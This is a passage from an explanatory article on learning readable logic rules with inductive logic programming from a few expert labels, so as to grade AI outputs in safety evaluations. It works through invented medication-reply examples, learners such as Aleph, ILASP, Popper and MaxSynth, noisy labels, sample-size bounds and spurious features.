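# Learning Logic Rules from a Few Expert Labels to Grade AI Outputs for Safety

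## What is inductive logic programming, and why use it to grade AI outputs?

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a form of machine learning that takes labelled examples and known facts and returns logical if-then rules that a person can read. Most machine learning instead produces a large collection of numbers, such as the weights of a neural network, and nobody can tell from the numbers alone why the system classified two similar cases differently. Stephen Muggleton founded the field under that name in 1991, building on two decades of work on learning in logic. Drug design was among its first practical uses. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2022) describes a 1992 case in which researchers gave an ILP system pairs of drugs, labelled by which was more active, and facts about the drugs' chemical structure. The system returned rules that a chemist could read and dispute,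 linking higher activity to particular chemical features at particular positions on the molecule.

People who test AI systems for safety have a similar problem. They need verdicts on very large numbers of AI outputs, many of which only a specialist can judge reliably. If a learner could extract a rule from a few dozen specialist verdicts, testers could use it to grade thousands more outputs, and the specialists could read the rule before anyone relied on it.

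### Safety evaluations and their graders

An evaluation is a test of an AI system in which the tester gives the system an input and applies grading logic to the output, according to the engineering blog of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A safety evaluation measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than any specific capability, according to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026). Some test cases are requests for something plainly harmful. Others are innocent requests that carry a high risk of accidental harm, and Anthropic's example is a user who asks for the appropriate dose of a drug. The dose question is harder to grade because nothing in the wording of the request or the tone of the answer shows whether the answer is dangerous, so the grader has to know whether the dose is right.

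Anthropic uses safety evaluation results to decide whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards it needs, and what the next round of safety training should work on. The company also concedes that by calling a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations that someone built. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) makes the same point from a biochemist's perspective, arguing that a safety evaluation is an experiment that measures behaviour under specific conditions, often by proxy. For example, a model's ability to spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols is not direct evidence that it can help someone rescue a failed experiment. The grader is also a proxy. A safety score is the share of outputs the grader labelled "safe", which equals the share that were actually safe only if the grader is right.

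A grader is a person, model or program that turns an output into a verdict. People trust specialists most, but specialists are slow and expensive. An LLM judge, a large language model prompted to grade, can read any text in any quantity, but the computation behind its verdict is opaque, and the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the verdict. A fixed code check, such as a program that looks for a forbidden command, takes almost no compute and gives the same answer every time, but critics call such checks brittle. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in hand-written safety rules, where strict rules block harmless operations and loose ones let dangerous operations through. It adds that the trained neural classifiers that might replace these rules cannot explain why they flagged anything.

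Expert labels, meaning specialists' verdicts on single outputs, are scarce because clinicians and security experts have other work. They are also hard to make reliable. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals generated by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and Baig and his co-authors then kept only the labels that the researchers held with strong confidence. The resulting benchmark contained 92 pairs of proposals, and human researchers agreed with its labels an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 reached 60%, where guessing would give about 50%. Picking the better research proposal is a vaguer task than spotting a dangerous dose, so we shouldn't assume the 77% applies to medicine. But the result does show that even a small set of labels can take a lot of work,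 and that experts can still disagree with them afterward.

### A rule and its parts

Suppose an AI system has answered four parents who asked about medicine for a child, and a clinician has labelled the answers. This example is invented and far too small for real use.

| Answer | gives_dose | asks_weight | uses_list | Clinician's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | yes | no | yes | unsafe |
| a2 | yes | yes | no | safe |
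| a3 | no | no | no | safe |
| a4 | yes | no | yes | unsafe |

One rule that fits these labels is: an answer is unsafe if it gives a dose and does not ask for the child's weight. In standard logical notation:

∀A. gives_dose(A) ∧ ¬asks_weight(A) → unsafe(A)

ILP systems usually put the conclusion first and write the same rule like this:

`unsafe(A) :- gives_dose(A), not asks_weight(A).`

Here `A` stands for any answer, `:-` means "if", and the comma means "and". The names `gives_dose`, `asks_weight` and `unsafe` are predicates, or named yes-or-no properties. A literal is a predicate or its negation. This rule's condition contains two literals, and the rule fires on an answer when both hold. ILP also allows predicates that relate two things, such as one answer contradicting an earlier one. Cropper and Dumančić count this among its main advantages over methods that need data in a flat table.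 Several rules with the same conclusion make up a rule set. If a second rule flagged every answer whose dose exceeds the legal maximum, an answer would count as unsafe if either rule fired.

The learner is given positive examples, negative examples and background knowledge. Positive examples are cases for which the conclusion is true, and negative examples are cases for which it is false. Since the conclusion here is "unsafe", the dangerous answers a1 and a4 are the positive examples. Background knowledge is everything else the learner is given about the cases, which includes the three columns of properties in the table and perhaps general facts, such as the maximum dose of each drug per kilogram. ILP usually treats anything that the background knowledge does not establish as true as false. This is called the closed-world assumption. It means that nobody has to list the false facts, but also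 that leaving out a true one can lead to a wrong verdict. If the person who filled in the table had overlooked that a2 asks for the child's weight, the rule would flag a2, and the verdict would not show that a fact was missing.

Two conditions define success in the classical version of the problem. Write B for the background knowledge, H for the learned rule set (the "hypothesis"), E⁺ for the positive examples and E⁻ for the negative ones, and read ⊨ as "logically entails". Then:

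- H is complete if B ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in E⁺, so that the rule set covers every positive example.
- H is consistent if B ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in E⁻, so that it covers no negative example.

A rule with the single literal `gives_dose` is complete, since it covers a1 and a4, but inconsistent, since it also covers the safe answer a2. Adding `not asks_weight` excludes a2 and satisfies both conditions. A rule that flags every answer containing a numbered list also satisfies both, since it covers only a1 and a4. This rule is one literal shorter, so an ILP system that prefers smaller hypotheses, as some do, would return it instead. The use of a list is a spurious feature, meaning that it matches the label in these four examples but has nothing to do with what makes an answer dangerous. Completeness and consistency cannot exclude the list rule because both conditions concern only the given examples.

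Real labels also contain mistakes, and often no rule satisfies both conditions. Most systems therefore look for a rule that covers as many positive and as few negative examples as possible. The default score in Aleph, a widely used ILP system, is the number of positives covered minus the number of negatives covered. This is reasonable for many purposes, but it gives equal weight to a missed unsafe answer and a false alarm. If there are 20 unsafe answers, a rule that catches 18 of them and wrongly flags three safe ones scores 15. A rule that catches 15 and raises no false alarms also scores 15, even though it misses five unsafe answers instead of two. Anyone who uses such a learner for safety grading has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and set the score accordingly.

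The last ingredient is language bias, the predicates and rule shapes that the learner is allowed to use. Without some restriction, the space of possible rules is infinite. Even with only 20 predicates, each of which a condition can include, negate or leave out, there are about 3.5 billion possible conditions. If the designer permits at most two literals per rule, 800 remain. A smaller space is easier to search, and fewer labels are needed to eliminate the wrong candidates. This partly explains why ILP can often learn from a handful of examples, and sometimes from one, as Cropper and Dumančić report. One of their illustrations is a technique similar to ILP that works out text transformations in Microsoft Excel from a user's examples, where asking the user for thousands would be impractical. Such tasks have exact right answers and a vocabulary that suits them, but neither is guaranteed when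 the labels are clinicians' verdicts. If the true reason an answer is dangerous involves a predicate that the designer left out, the learner can't find it, however many labels it is given.

### From expert labels to a working grader

Applied to AI outputs, the method has four steps.

1. Experts label a sample of outputs as safe or unsafe. They may add reasons, but the basic method needs only the verdicts.
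2. A person, a program or a language model turns each output into predicates, by going through the agreed list and recording which properties hold.
3. An ILP learner searches the rules that the language bias permits and returns one, or a rule set, that fits the labels well.
4. People inspect the result, correct it if necessary, and check it on held-out data, which are labelled cases that the learner never saw. Only then does it grade new outputs.

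The second step is still needed after the rules have been learned. A logical rule cannot be applied directly to prose, so every new answer must first be converted into predicates, which makes the conversion part of the grader. If a language model does the converting, the grader still contains the opaque component that made people uneasy about LLM judges, but with a smaller job. The model determines whether an answer asks for the child's weight, for example, and the rule then determines whether the answer is unsafe. This may well be an improvement, because narrow factual questions are easier to check than a broad verdict.

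### What "auditable" has to mean

The main argument for a learned rule is that people can audit it. "Auditable" can mean at least three things, and one could be true of a grader while another is false.

One claim is that people can trace each verdict. This is true almost by construction when the rules flag an output, because an auditor can identify the rule that fired and the facts that triggered it, then repeat the derivation by hand. The explanation depends on the recorded facts, which may be wrong. A "safe" verdict is less informative because it means only that no rule fired. An answer that is dangerous in a way no predicate describes will pass and leave nothing to trace.

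Another claim is that people can edit the rule and foresee the effect. Logic guarantees that adding a literal to a rule's condition can only reduce the set of outputs the rule flags, and that deleting one can only enlarge it. A clinician who wants to exempt answers that send the parent to a pharmacist can add `not refers_to_pharmacist` and be certain that the change creates no new alarms, though not that the exemption is medically wise. Rewording an LLM judge's prompt comes with no comparable guarantee.

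The remaining claim is that people can find a rule's errors by reading it. Cropper and Dumančić hold that people can easily read logic programs because logic resembles natural language. They may be right, but someone can understand a rule and still miss that it is wrong. Most readers would question a rule that flags numbered lists. A rule that flags every answer without the words "consult your doctor" looks much more sensible, but it could be just as spurious if the unsafe answers in the sample happened to lack the phrase. Only an experiment that gives people faulty rules to read can show how often they notice the errors.

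### How much direct work exists

Very little work uses ILP to grade AI outputs for safety. The closest published system is AutoSpec (Ma and colleagues, June 2026), which uses ILP to revise safety rules for AI agents. It works on traces, the recorded sequences of an agent's actions and their results, and adjusts expert-written rules to fit users' safe-or-unsafe labels. Well before language models, researchers also derived rules from ethicists' judgements about particular cases. Some recent work takes a similar approach without ILP. *RLIE* (2025), for example, uses logistic regression, a statistical method that gives each rule a weight, to combine plain-language rules generated by a language model, but it doesn't grade outputs for safety. Studies that use ILP to grade the safety of free-text answers, like those in the dose example, are hard to find and may not exist, so the case for doing this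 rests for now on evidence from related tasks.

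## How does a learner get from labelled outputs to a rule?

An ILP learner searches the rules its language bias allows for the one that does best on the labels, without trying them all. The following invented example, with eight replies to medication questions, is small enough to check by hand.

| Reply | gives_dose | checks_history | short_reply | Expert label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | unsafe |
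| 5, 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | safe |
| 7, 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | safe |

A 1 means the property holds. `checks_history` holds when the reply asks about the patient's conditions and other medicines, and `short_reply` holds when the reply is under, say, 50 words. Replies 1 to 4 are the positive examples.

### From general rules to specific ones

A condition can include each of the three predicates, negate it or leave it out, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 conditions. One of these is the empty condition, which flags every reply. A learner could test all 27, but this stops working at realistic sizes. With 20 predicates, there are 800 rules even if each has only one or two literals, and these rules form about 85 million sets of up to three rules.

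Ordering rules by generality makes the search manageable. One rule is more general than another if it covers everything the other covers. Learners usually check this from the text of the rules, using a test called θ-subsumption. Rule C₁ subsumes rule C₂ if some substitution θ for the variables of C₁ makes every literal of C₁ appear in C₂ (C₁θ ⊆ C₂). All the literals here are about one variable, the reply, so a rule subsumes another if its condition's literals are a subset of the other's. Thus `gives_dose` is more general than `gives_dose, not checks_history`.

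Cropper and Dumančić describe how learners use this order to skip candidates. If a rule misses an unsafe reply, every more specific rule misses it too. If a rule flags a safe reply, every more general rule also flags it. For example, `checks_history` flags none of the four unsafe replies, so the learner can ignore the eight longer conditions that contain it.

A top-down learner starts with the empty condition, which covers all eight replies, four of them wrongly. It then specialises the rule, adding literals to exclude the safe replies. Adding `gives_dose` excludes replies 7 and 8 but still leaves 5 and 6. Adding `not checks_history` excludes those as well:

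`unsafe(A) :- gives_dose(A), not checks_history(A).`

This rule fits all eight labels, and a clinician could defend it. But the learner could also have added `short_reply` at the first step, which excludes all four safe replies at once:

`unsafe(A) :- short_reply(A).`

This rule also fits all eight labels and has one fewer literal. In total, five of the 27 conditions fit. The other three are `gives_dose, short_reply`, `not checks_history, short_reply`, and all three literals together. A greedy learner, which always adds the literal with the best immediate score, picks `short_reply` first. If the score is positives covered minus negatives covered, `short_reply` scores 4 − 0 = 4, while `gives_dose` and `not checks_history` each score 4 − 2 = 2.

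Specialising a rule only ever shrinks its coverage, so it cannot help with an unsafe reply that the rule misses. For that, the learner adds another rule. Suppose the clinician labels a ninth reply unsafe, and this one is long, checks the patient's history and gives no dose. Perhaps it told the patient to stop taking a prescribed drug. Neither of the two rules above covers it. The learner keeps the rule it has, sets aside the unsafe replies which that rule covers, and searches again for a rule that covers the remaining one:

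`unsafe(A) :- checks_history(A), not gives_dose(A).`

The learner repeats this until no unsafe reply remains, a procedure called a covering loop. The new rule fits the labels but makes no medical sense, because it flags replies that ask about a patient's history and don't give a dose. None of the three predicates expresses the real reason for the unsafe label, so the learner had no sensible rule available.

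### Progol and Aleph: start from one example

Progol, which Muggleton introduced in 1995, and its successor Aleph both use a covering loop, but they narrow the search before each pass. They pick one positive example and build the most specific rule that covers it, known as the bottom clause. If the language bias permits negated literals, the bottom clause for reply 1 is:

`unsafe(A) :- gives_dose(A), not checks_history(A), short_reply(A).`

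Any rule that covers reply 1 must be a generalisation of this one, so the learner considers only the rules it can make by deleting literals from it. This reduces the number of candidates from 27 to 8. With 20 predicates, it reduces the number from 3.5 billion to about a million.

Background knowledge can make the bottom clause longer. In an example from Cropper and Dumančić, the learner is given a red square, along with the facts that squares are rectangles and rectangles are polygons, so the bottom clause includes red, square, rectangle and polygon. A medical learner given a list of opioids could likewise include "names an opioid" in the bottom clause for a reply that mentions only codeine. This lets it find a rule at the right level of generality even when nobody recorded that the reply names an opioid.

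Aleph starts with general rules and tries shorter rules before longer ones. On the eight replies, it reaches `short_reply`, which scores 4, before any condition with two literals. Four longer conditions also score 4, but none scores higher, so Aleph keeps `short_reply`. Progol instead orders its candidates with a best-first method called A* search.

Methods that work from examples in this way are usually fast. But Aleph selects one rule at a time and never re-evaluates the set as a whole. Two rules that each looked best when Aleph selected them may together be longer or less accurate than another pair, so Aleph doesn't guarantee that its set of rules is the shortest or the most accurate.

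### ILASP: give the whole task to a solver

ILASP (Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs) considers whole rule sets. It uses answer set programming, in which a person writes rules and constraints and a general-purpose solver finds the sets of facts, or answer sets, that satisfy them. A simpler forerunner, ASPAL, illustrates the approach. It writes out every rule that the language bias permits, attaches an on-off switch to each, and has the solver find the smallest group of switched-on rules that gives the right verdicts. The medication example has 26 rules with a non-empty condition, which gives 2²⁶, or about 67 million, possible rule sets. The solver doesn't test these one by one, because each conflict it finds can exclude many sets at once.

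ILASP's *Partial Interpretations*, a page of the system's documentation, gives a format in which each example carries its own facts. A tester could enter replies 1 and 5 like this:

`#pos({unsafe}, {}, {gives_dose. short_reply.}).`

`#pos({}, {unsafe}, {gives_dose. checks_history.}).`

The first pair of braces holds what must follow, the second holds what must not follow, and the third holds the facts about the reply. Both lines begin with `#pos`, even though reply 5 is safe, because `#pos` in ILASP means that at least one answer set must match the description.

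Law, Russo and Broda (2020), in *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*, describe several generations of the algorithm. The version called ILASP2i uses counterexamples to avoid handling all the examples at once. On the eight replies it could proceed as follows:

1. The empty rule set misses reply 1, so ILASP2i looks for a shortest rule set that gets reply 1 right. It might find `gives_dose`.
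2. That rule wrongly flags reply 5. The shortest rules that get both replies right are `not checks_history` and `short_reply`, and ILASP2i might return `not checks_history`.
3. That rule wrongly flags reply 7. Only `short_reply` gets all three replies right with a single literal in its condition.
4. No reply contradicts `short_reply`, so ILASP2i returns it.

The slow part of the search used only three of the eight replies. In the experiments that Law and colleagues report, using only some of the examples in this way made ILASP2i over a hundred times faster than its predecessor on some tasks with hundreds of examples. Unlike Aleph, ILASP2i also guarantees that no rule set shorter than the one it returns fits the labels. But the guarantee covers only length, and here the shortest rule that fits is the spurious one, so the learner is certain to return it.

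Every ILASP version the 2020 paper covers starts by listing every possible rule, which becomes impractical when there are many predicates or long conditions. The same team built FastLAS, which avoids this for a restricted class of tasks by generating a much smaller list that is certain to contain at least one best solution. FastLAS also lets users define their own scoring function.

### Popper: learn from rules that fail

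Popper does not write out the list of candidates. Cropper and Morel (2020), in *Learning programs by learning from failures*, named the system after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science progresses by refuting hypotheses. The system generates a candidate, tests it on the examples, and uses each failure to constrain what it generates next. It tries candidates from smallest to largest, so the first to succeed is as small as possible.

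The original Popper could not use "not", so for the medication example the designer would have to supply an opposite predicate, such as `no_history_check`. With four predicates there are 15 non-empty conditions. Suppose Popper tries `checks_history` first. It covers no unsafe reply, and adding literals cannot make it cover one, so Popper discards the seven longer conditions that contain it. Popper also excludes the rule from larger rule sets, where it would add length without catching anything. Popper next tries `gives_dose`, which catches all four unsafe replies but is too general because it also flags replies 5 and 6. Popper discards every rule set that contains this rule, since those sets would also flag replies 5 and 6, but longer versions of the rule remain possible. Popper then tries `short_reply`, which succeeds, so it stops before trying any condition with two literals.

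If the designer had left `short_reply` out of the vocabulary, Popper would have run out of one-literal conditions and moved on to two-literal ones. The only candidate left at that size is `gives_dose, no_history_check`, the rule a clinician could defend. So the choice of predicates, not the search method, decided the outcome here.

This kind of pruning matters much more in larger spaces. Two of Cropper and Morel's experiments had spaces of about 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ possible rules, and the second is too large to list in full. ILASP can reject a rule set only by reasoning about rules it has already listed, whereas Popper's constraints describe the form of a rule and apply to candidates Popper has not yet generated.

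### Exceptions written with "not"

Many safety rules have the form "this is unsafe, except when ...". In a textbook example of this form, Law, Russo and Broda, in *Logic-based Learning of Answer Set Programs*, give the learner a sparrow that flies and a penguin that does not, along with the background knowledge that both are birds. The rule "it flies if it is a bird" wrongly covers the penguin, and adding `not penguin` corrects it. Without "not", the learner would need a separate rule for sparrows, another for robins, and so on, and these rules would not cover a species missing from the examples. In the medication example, `not checks_history` works the same way, making it unsafe to give a dose unless the patient's history is checked.

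Under the closed-world assumption, "not" means "cannot be proved". This makes the logic non-monotonic, so new information can cancel an old conclusion. For example, adding the fact that reply 1 includes a question about the patient's history removes the verdict "unsafe". Added rules can have the same effect. Suppose one rule flags every reply that gives a dose and is `not exempt`, and another defines `exempt`. Adding a rule that exempts more of these replies then reduces the number flagged.

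When rules are non-monotonic, a later rule could undo an earlier rule's coverage of an example, as Law and colleagues point out. This is a problem for covering loops, which assume that a covered example stays covered. ILASP therefore learns a completely new rule set at each step and checks it against all the examples. Popper's pruning has a similar problem because it assumes that adding a rule never removes a conclusion. Cerna and Cropper (2024) built NOPI, which combines a limited form of negation with the invention of new predicates.

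### When some of the labels are wrong

A learner that has to fit every label will also fit the experts' mistakes. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) describes the usual symptom, extra rules that only cover mislabelled examples. The strange rule for the ninth reply could be one of these. The learner can't distinguish a real danger that the clinician saw from a wrongly ticked box.

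One solution is to put a price on each error. ILASP lets the user attach a penalty to every example, and then looks for the rule set H that minimises

score(H) = |H| + Σ pen(e), summed over the examples e that H gets wrong.

Here |H| is the number of literals in H, including each rule's conclusion, so `unsafe :- short_reply` has length 2. To cover the ninth reply, the learner needs an extra rule of length 3. If the penalty for getting that reply wrong is 1, leaving it uncovered gives a lower total, but if the penalty is 5, adding the rule does. With a penalty of 1 each, it would take four such replies before the extra rule lowered the total. A user can also set an infinite penalty, which means that the rule set must get the example right, as *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) explains in an application of ILASP.

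A separate penalty for each label suits expert labels because experts are surer of some verdicts than others. A tester might set a penalty of 10 for a label on which three clinicians agreed and 1 for a label they disputed. The tester would choose these numbers by judgement, but anyone could read them.

Penalties also make the search harder. One counterexample is enough to reject a rule set when every label is binding, but it only adds a penalty when labels can be wrong, so ILASP2i may need to collect many similar counterexamples before it changes its rule set. ILASP3 handles this by finding which other examples a rule set must get wrong for the same reason and counting all their penalties together.

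Another approach starts from the principle of minimum description length (MDL). Imagine sending the eight labels to someone who already has the table of predicates. You could send a rule set together with a list of the replies it gets wrong. The principle recommends the rule set that makes the whole message shortest, which means minimising L(H) + L(E|H), the length of the rules plus the length of the examples E once the recipient has the rules. There is some debate about how to measure the second part in logic. Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data*, simply count the errors:

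cost(H) = size(H) + fn(H) + fp(H)

Here size(H) is the number of literals, fn(H) is the number of unsafe replies that H misses (false negatives), and fp(H) is the number of safe replies that it flags (false positives). This equals ILASP's score with every penalty set to 1.

Their system, MaxSynth, adapts Popper to this objective. Popper discards any rule set that flags a safe reply, along with everything more general, but when labels may be wrong, the best rule set under this objective might be among those discarded. MaxSynth therefore prunes more cautiously. For example, it drops a specialised rule only when it has more literals than the number of positive examples its parent covers. MaxSynth keeps small rules that catch at least one positive example, even if they also flag safe replies, and passes them to an optimisation program that finds the best combination under the same objective.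 Hocquette and colleagues report that MaxSynth can handle moderate noise, up to about 30%, on tasks that include drug design and game playing.

Some learners, such as the one in *Efficient rule induction by ignoring pointless rules* (2025), minimise the number of errors first and use the number of literals only to break ties. Such a learner would add the strange rule for the ninth reply, because removing one error outweighs any amount of extra length. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) instead lets the user state how much noise to expect, which could be useful when testers have already measured how often their experts disagree.

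### The eight replies again

The costs of the main candidates for the original eight replies, under the MDL objective, are as follows.

| Rule set | Literals | Missed unsafe replies | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| `gives_dose` | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| `gives_dose, not checks_history` | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| `short_reply` | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The learner returns `short_reply`. A learner that picks the shortest rule that fits perfectly also returns it, as does one that minimises errors first and length second.

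Changing the weight given to each type of error does not change which rule is chosen here. Hocquette and colleagues note that their objective extends easily to α·size + β·fn + γ·fp, where α, β and γ are positive whole numbers. A tester who worries more about missed dangers (fn) than false alarms (fp) can make β larger than γ. But neither of the two rules that fit makes any errors on these replies, so β and γ multiply zero and the choice depends only on length. Only different predicates, different labels or a different preference about length could change the result.

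Suppose the clinician now labels one more reply, which says only "Please ask your pharmacist". It is short, gives no dose and is safe. A learner that requires a perfect fit must drop `short_reply` immediately. An MDL learner can keep it, because the new false alarm raises its description length only from 2 to 3, which ties with the intended rule, `gives_dose, not checks_history`. If the clinician also labels as safe a short reply that gives a dose after checking the patient's history, `short_reply` and its closest rival both have a description length of 4. The intended rule stays at 3, so the learner chooses it. A learner that tolerates wrong labels therefore needs more correct ones before it changes its rule. If the data contain no short safe replies, there is no counterexample to `short_reply` and no reason for later refinement to change it.

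The usual justification for preferring short rules is Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are better. Hocquette and Cropper (2026), in *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming*, distinguish two versions of it. The first, which few people dispute, is that if two rules are equally accurate on new cases, the simpler one is preferable because simplicity is good in itself. The second, stronger version is that if two rules fit the training examples equally well, the simpler one will probably do better on new cases. Choosing `short_reply` depends on the second version, which Hocquette and Cropper regard as generally incorrect.

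They also extended Popper to find the best possible rule set under each of seven objectives, and compared the results on more than 1,000 tasks in over 20 domains. No objective was always best, though minimising training errors and minimising description length did best overall. Preferring shorter rule sets sometimes improved accuracy on new cases and sometimes reduced it. The tasks included image reasoning, program synthesis and games, and none involved safety labels, but the results are good evidence against treating a rule's brevity as a sign that it is right.

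Hocquette and Cropper also found that the MDL objective works poorly with few positive examples, which is a serious problem when there are few expert labels. In the example with eight replies, the penalty for returning no rules is one point per unsafe reply, while the penalty for the intended rule is 3 points however many unsafe replies it catches. With only three unsafe replies, learning the rule is therefore no better than learning nothing, and with two it is worse. A tester could fix this by raising β, for example so that the penalty for each missed unsafe reply is 5 points, but then the learner would also add the strange rule for the ninth reply.

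## How few expert labels are enough?

A coin-tossing example in the ILASP documentation shows how few examples ILP can need when the language bias is narrow. The learner gets the results of tossing three coins twice and returns two general rules, which together mean that every coin lands on heads or tails but never both. The rules allow the first coin to land on tails, although it came up heads both times. Two rounds of tosses were enough because whoever set up the task had supplied exactly the right vocabulary (`heads`, `tails` and `coin`). One round would have been too few, since a plain list of the results would have been shorter than the rules.

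Safety grading leaves a learner many more ways to be wrong. Twenty yes-or-no predicates give 2²⁰ (about a million) possible descriptions of an output, and a learner with no language bias could choose a verdict for each one separately. If the designer permits only single rules of up to three literals, the learner has only 40 + 760 + 9,120 = 9,920 hypotheses to choose from.

This saves labels, but an expert has to spend time deciding which 20 properties matter and how long a rule can be. Cropper and Dumančić note that domain experts have often written ILP's background knowledge by hand. They say this is difficult and expensive, and that critics of ILP commonly object to it. A grader that learned from 20 labels may also have needed weeks of work to define the properties its rules can use.

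### The sample-size bound

Learning theory gives a number of labels that is always enough for a learner whose rule fits all its data. Cropper, Morel and Muggleton (2019), in *Learning higher-order logic programs*, apply it to ILP under the name of the Blumer bound:

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

- m is the number of labelled outputs.
- |H| is the number of hypotheses that the language bias permits (not the length of one rule set, as in ILASP's score).
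- ε is the highest error rate on new outputs that the tester will accept.
- δ is the risk the tester will accept that the learned rule does worse than ε.

The proof considers bad rules, meaning those whose error rate on new outputs exceeds ε. A bad rule gives the right verdict on a randomly drawn output with probability below 1 − ε, so it matches m independent labels with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them matches all the labels is at most |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ, as *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains. This upper limit is at most δ once m reaches the bound.

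For 9,920 rules, 10% error and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the bound is (9.20 + 3.00)/0.1, or about 122 labels. Other kinds of language bias give different bounds for the same error and confidence.

| What the language bias permits | Hypotheses | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 20 predicates, one rule of up to two literals | 800 | 97 |
| 20 predicates, one rule of up to three literals | 9,920 | 122 |
| 200 predicates, one rule of up to three literals | 10.6 million | 192 |
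| 20 predicates, up to three rules of up to two literals | 85 million | 213 |
| 20 predicates, any verdict for any description | 2 to the power of 1,048,576 | 7.3 million |

The bound depends on the logarithm of |H|, so ten times as many predicates require only 70 more labels. Halving the permitted error to 5% has a larger effect, doubling the requirement to 244 labels, and 1% error requires 1,220.

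A good choice of vocabulary can also reduce the number of labels needed by making the right rule shorter. Cropper and colleagues describe a program that decrypts messages. It takes seven rules in a basic vocabulary but only three if the learner also has `map`, an operation that applies a step to every item in a list. Adding `map` enlarges the vocabulary but makes the hypothesis space over a hundred million times smaller. At 10% error and 95% confidence, the bound falls from about 500 examples to about 310.

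*Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) emphasises that the guarantee concerns errors on new cases, not on the training sample. The guarantee holds only if the tester draws the labelled outputs independently, from the same source as the outputs the rule will later grade, and fixes the list of permitted rules before looking at the labels. A tester who adds a predicate after seeing which outputs the experts flagged enlarges the hypothesis space by everything they might have added.

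A grader with a 10% error rate may also be useless if unsafe outputs are rare. In *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, raters classified 20 of 220 chatbot replies to parents' questions about vitamin D deficiency as unsafe. A grader that flagged nothing would be wrong on only 9.1% of those replies but would miss every unsafe one. To rule out such a grader, the tester has to set ε well below the share of unsafe outputs, which could require a thousand labels or more.

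The bound is a worst case, so learners often do better than it guarantees. For 9,920 rules and 20 labels, it guarantees only an error rate below 61%, which is worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. MedEthEx, an early system that learned from ethicists' judgements, had four training cases, so any confidence in its rule needs a justification other than this bound.

### Rules that fit by luck

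A simpler calculation shows what can go wrong with very few labels. Suppose that none of the predicates has anything to do with safety, and that each is true of half the outputs. A rule with k literals then fires on a given output with probability 1/2ᵏ. To fit the labels perfectly, it must fire on all u unsafe outputs and on none of the s safe ones. With n predicates there are C(n, k) · 2ᵏ rules of length k, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k predicates from n. The expected number of perfect fits is therefore:

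Σ C(n, k) · 2ᵏ · (1/2ᵏ)ᵘ · (1 − 1/2ᵏ)ˢ, summed over k = 1, 2, 3

With 20 predicates and four labels of each kind, the three terms are 0.16, 0.94 and 1.31, so on average about 2.4 meaningless rules fit all eight labels.

| Labels | 20 predicates | 200 predicates |
|---|---|---|
| 4 unsafe, 4 safe | 2.4 | 1,600 |
| 10 unsafe, 10 safe | 0.00008 | 0.007 |
| 2 unsafe, 18 safe | 13 | 15,000 |

Going from eight labels to twenty almost eliminates lucky fits if the labels are balanced. If only two of the twenty outputs are unsafe, there are more lucky fits than with eight balanced labels, because a three-literal rule fires so rarely that it easily avoids the safe outputs. A random sample would often be this unbalanced if about a tenth of the outputs were unsafe, as in the vitamin D study. A tester who wants ten unsafe examples would then have to collect about 110 random replies or look for unsafe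 ones deliberately. Deliberate selection reduces lucky fits, but the sample no longer matches the outputs to be graded, so the bound no longer applies directly.

The formula assumes that the predicates are independent of the label and of one another, and that the outputs are independent of one another. These assumptions fail on real data. Replies that name a drug are more likely to give a dose, and twenty replies to slight variations of one prompt may provide little more information than a single reply. The figures are therefore rough guides, but they do show how much harm a long list of irrelevant predicates can do. *Forgetting to learn logic programs* (2019) offers a partial remedy. It shows that dropping background predicates can reduce both the hypothesis space and the number of examples needed, though finding the best set to drop is computationally hard.

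Twenty balanced labels are enough here, while the bound requires 122, because the two calculations concern different mistakes. A rule made of irrelevant predicates is wrong on about half of a balanced sample, so it is very unlikely to match all twenty labels. A rule that is wrong on one output in ten matches all the labels on twenty randomly chosen outputs 12% of the time, and the bound has to allow for thousands of such rules.

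Neither calculation helps with a spurious feature that accompanies the label throughout the data source. Suppose a chatbot keeps its replies short whenever it skips the patient's history, so that its dangerous replies are all short and its safe ones are all long. `short_reply` then fits the first eight labels and would fit the next eight thousand. The bound still holds, since the rule makes few errors on replies from that chatbot, but the rule fails when the developer releases a new version that writes long dangerous replies. More labels from the same source rule out features that match the label by coincidence. To rule out a feature like `short_reply`, the tester needs cases where the feature and the danger don't occur together, such as long dangerous replies or short safe ones.

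### How far experts agree

Both calculations also assume that each output has one correct label. To measure how far experts agree, researchers often use Cohen's kappa for two raters or Fleiss' kappa for more:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of verdicts on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often they use each label. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Krippendorff's α and Gwet's AC2 use a similar scale. For numerical scores, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of variation that comes from real differences between the outputs.

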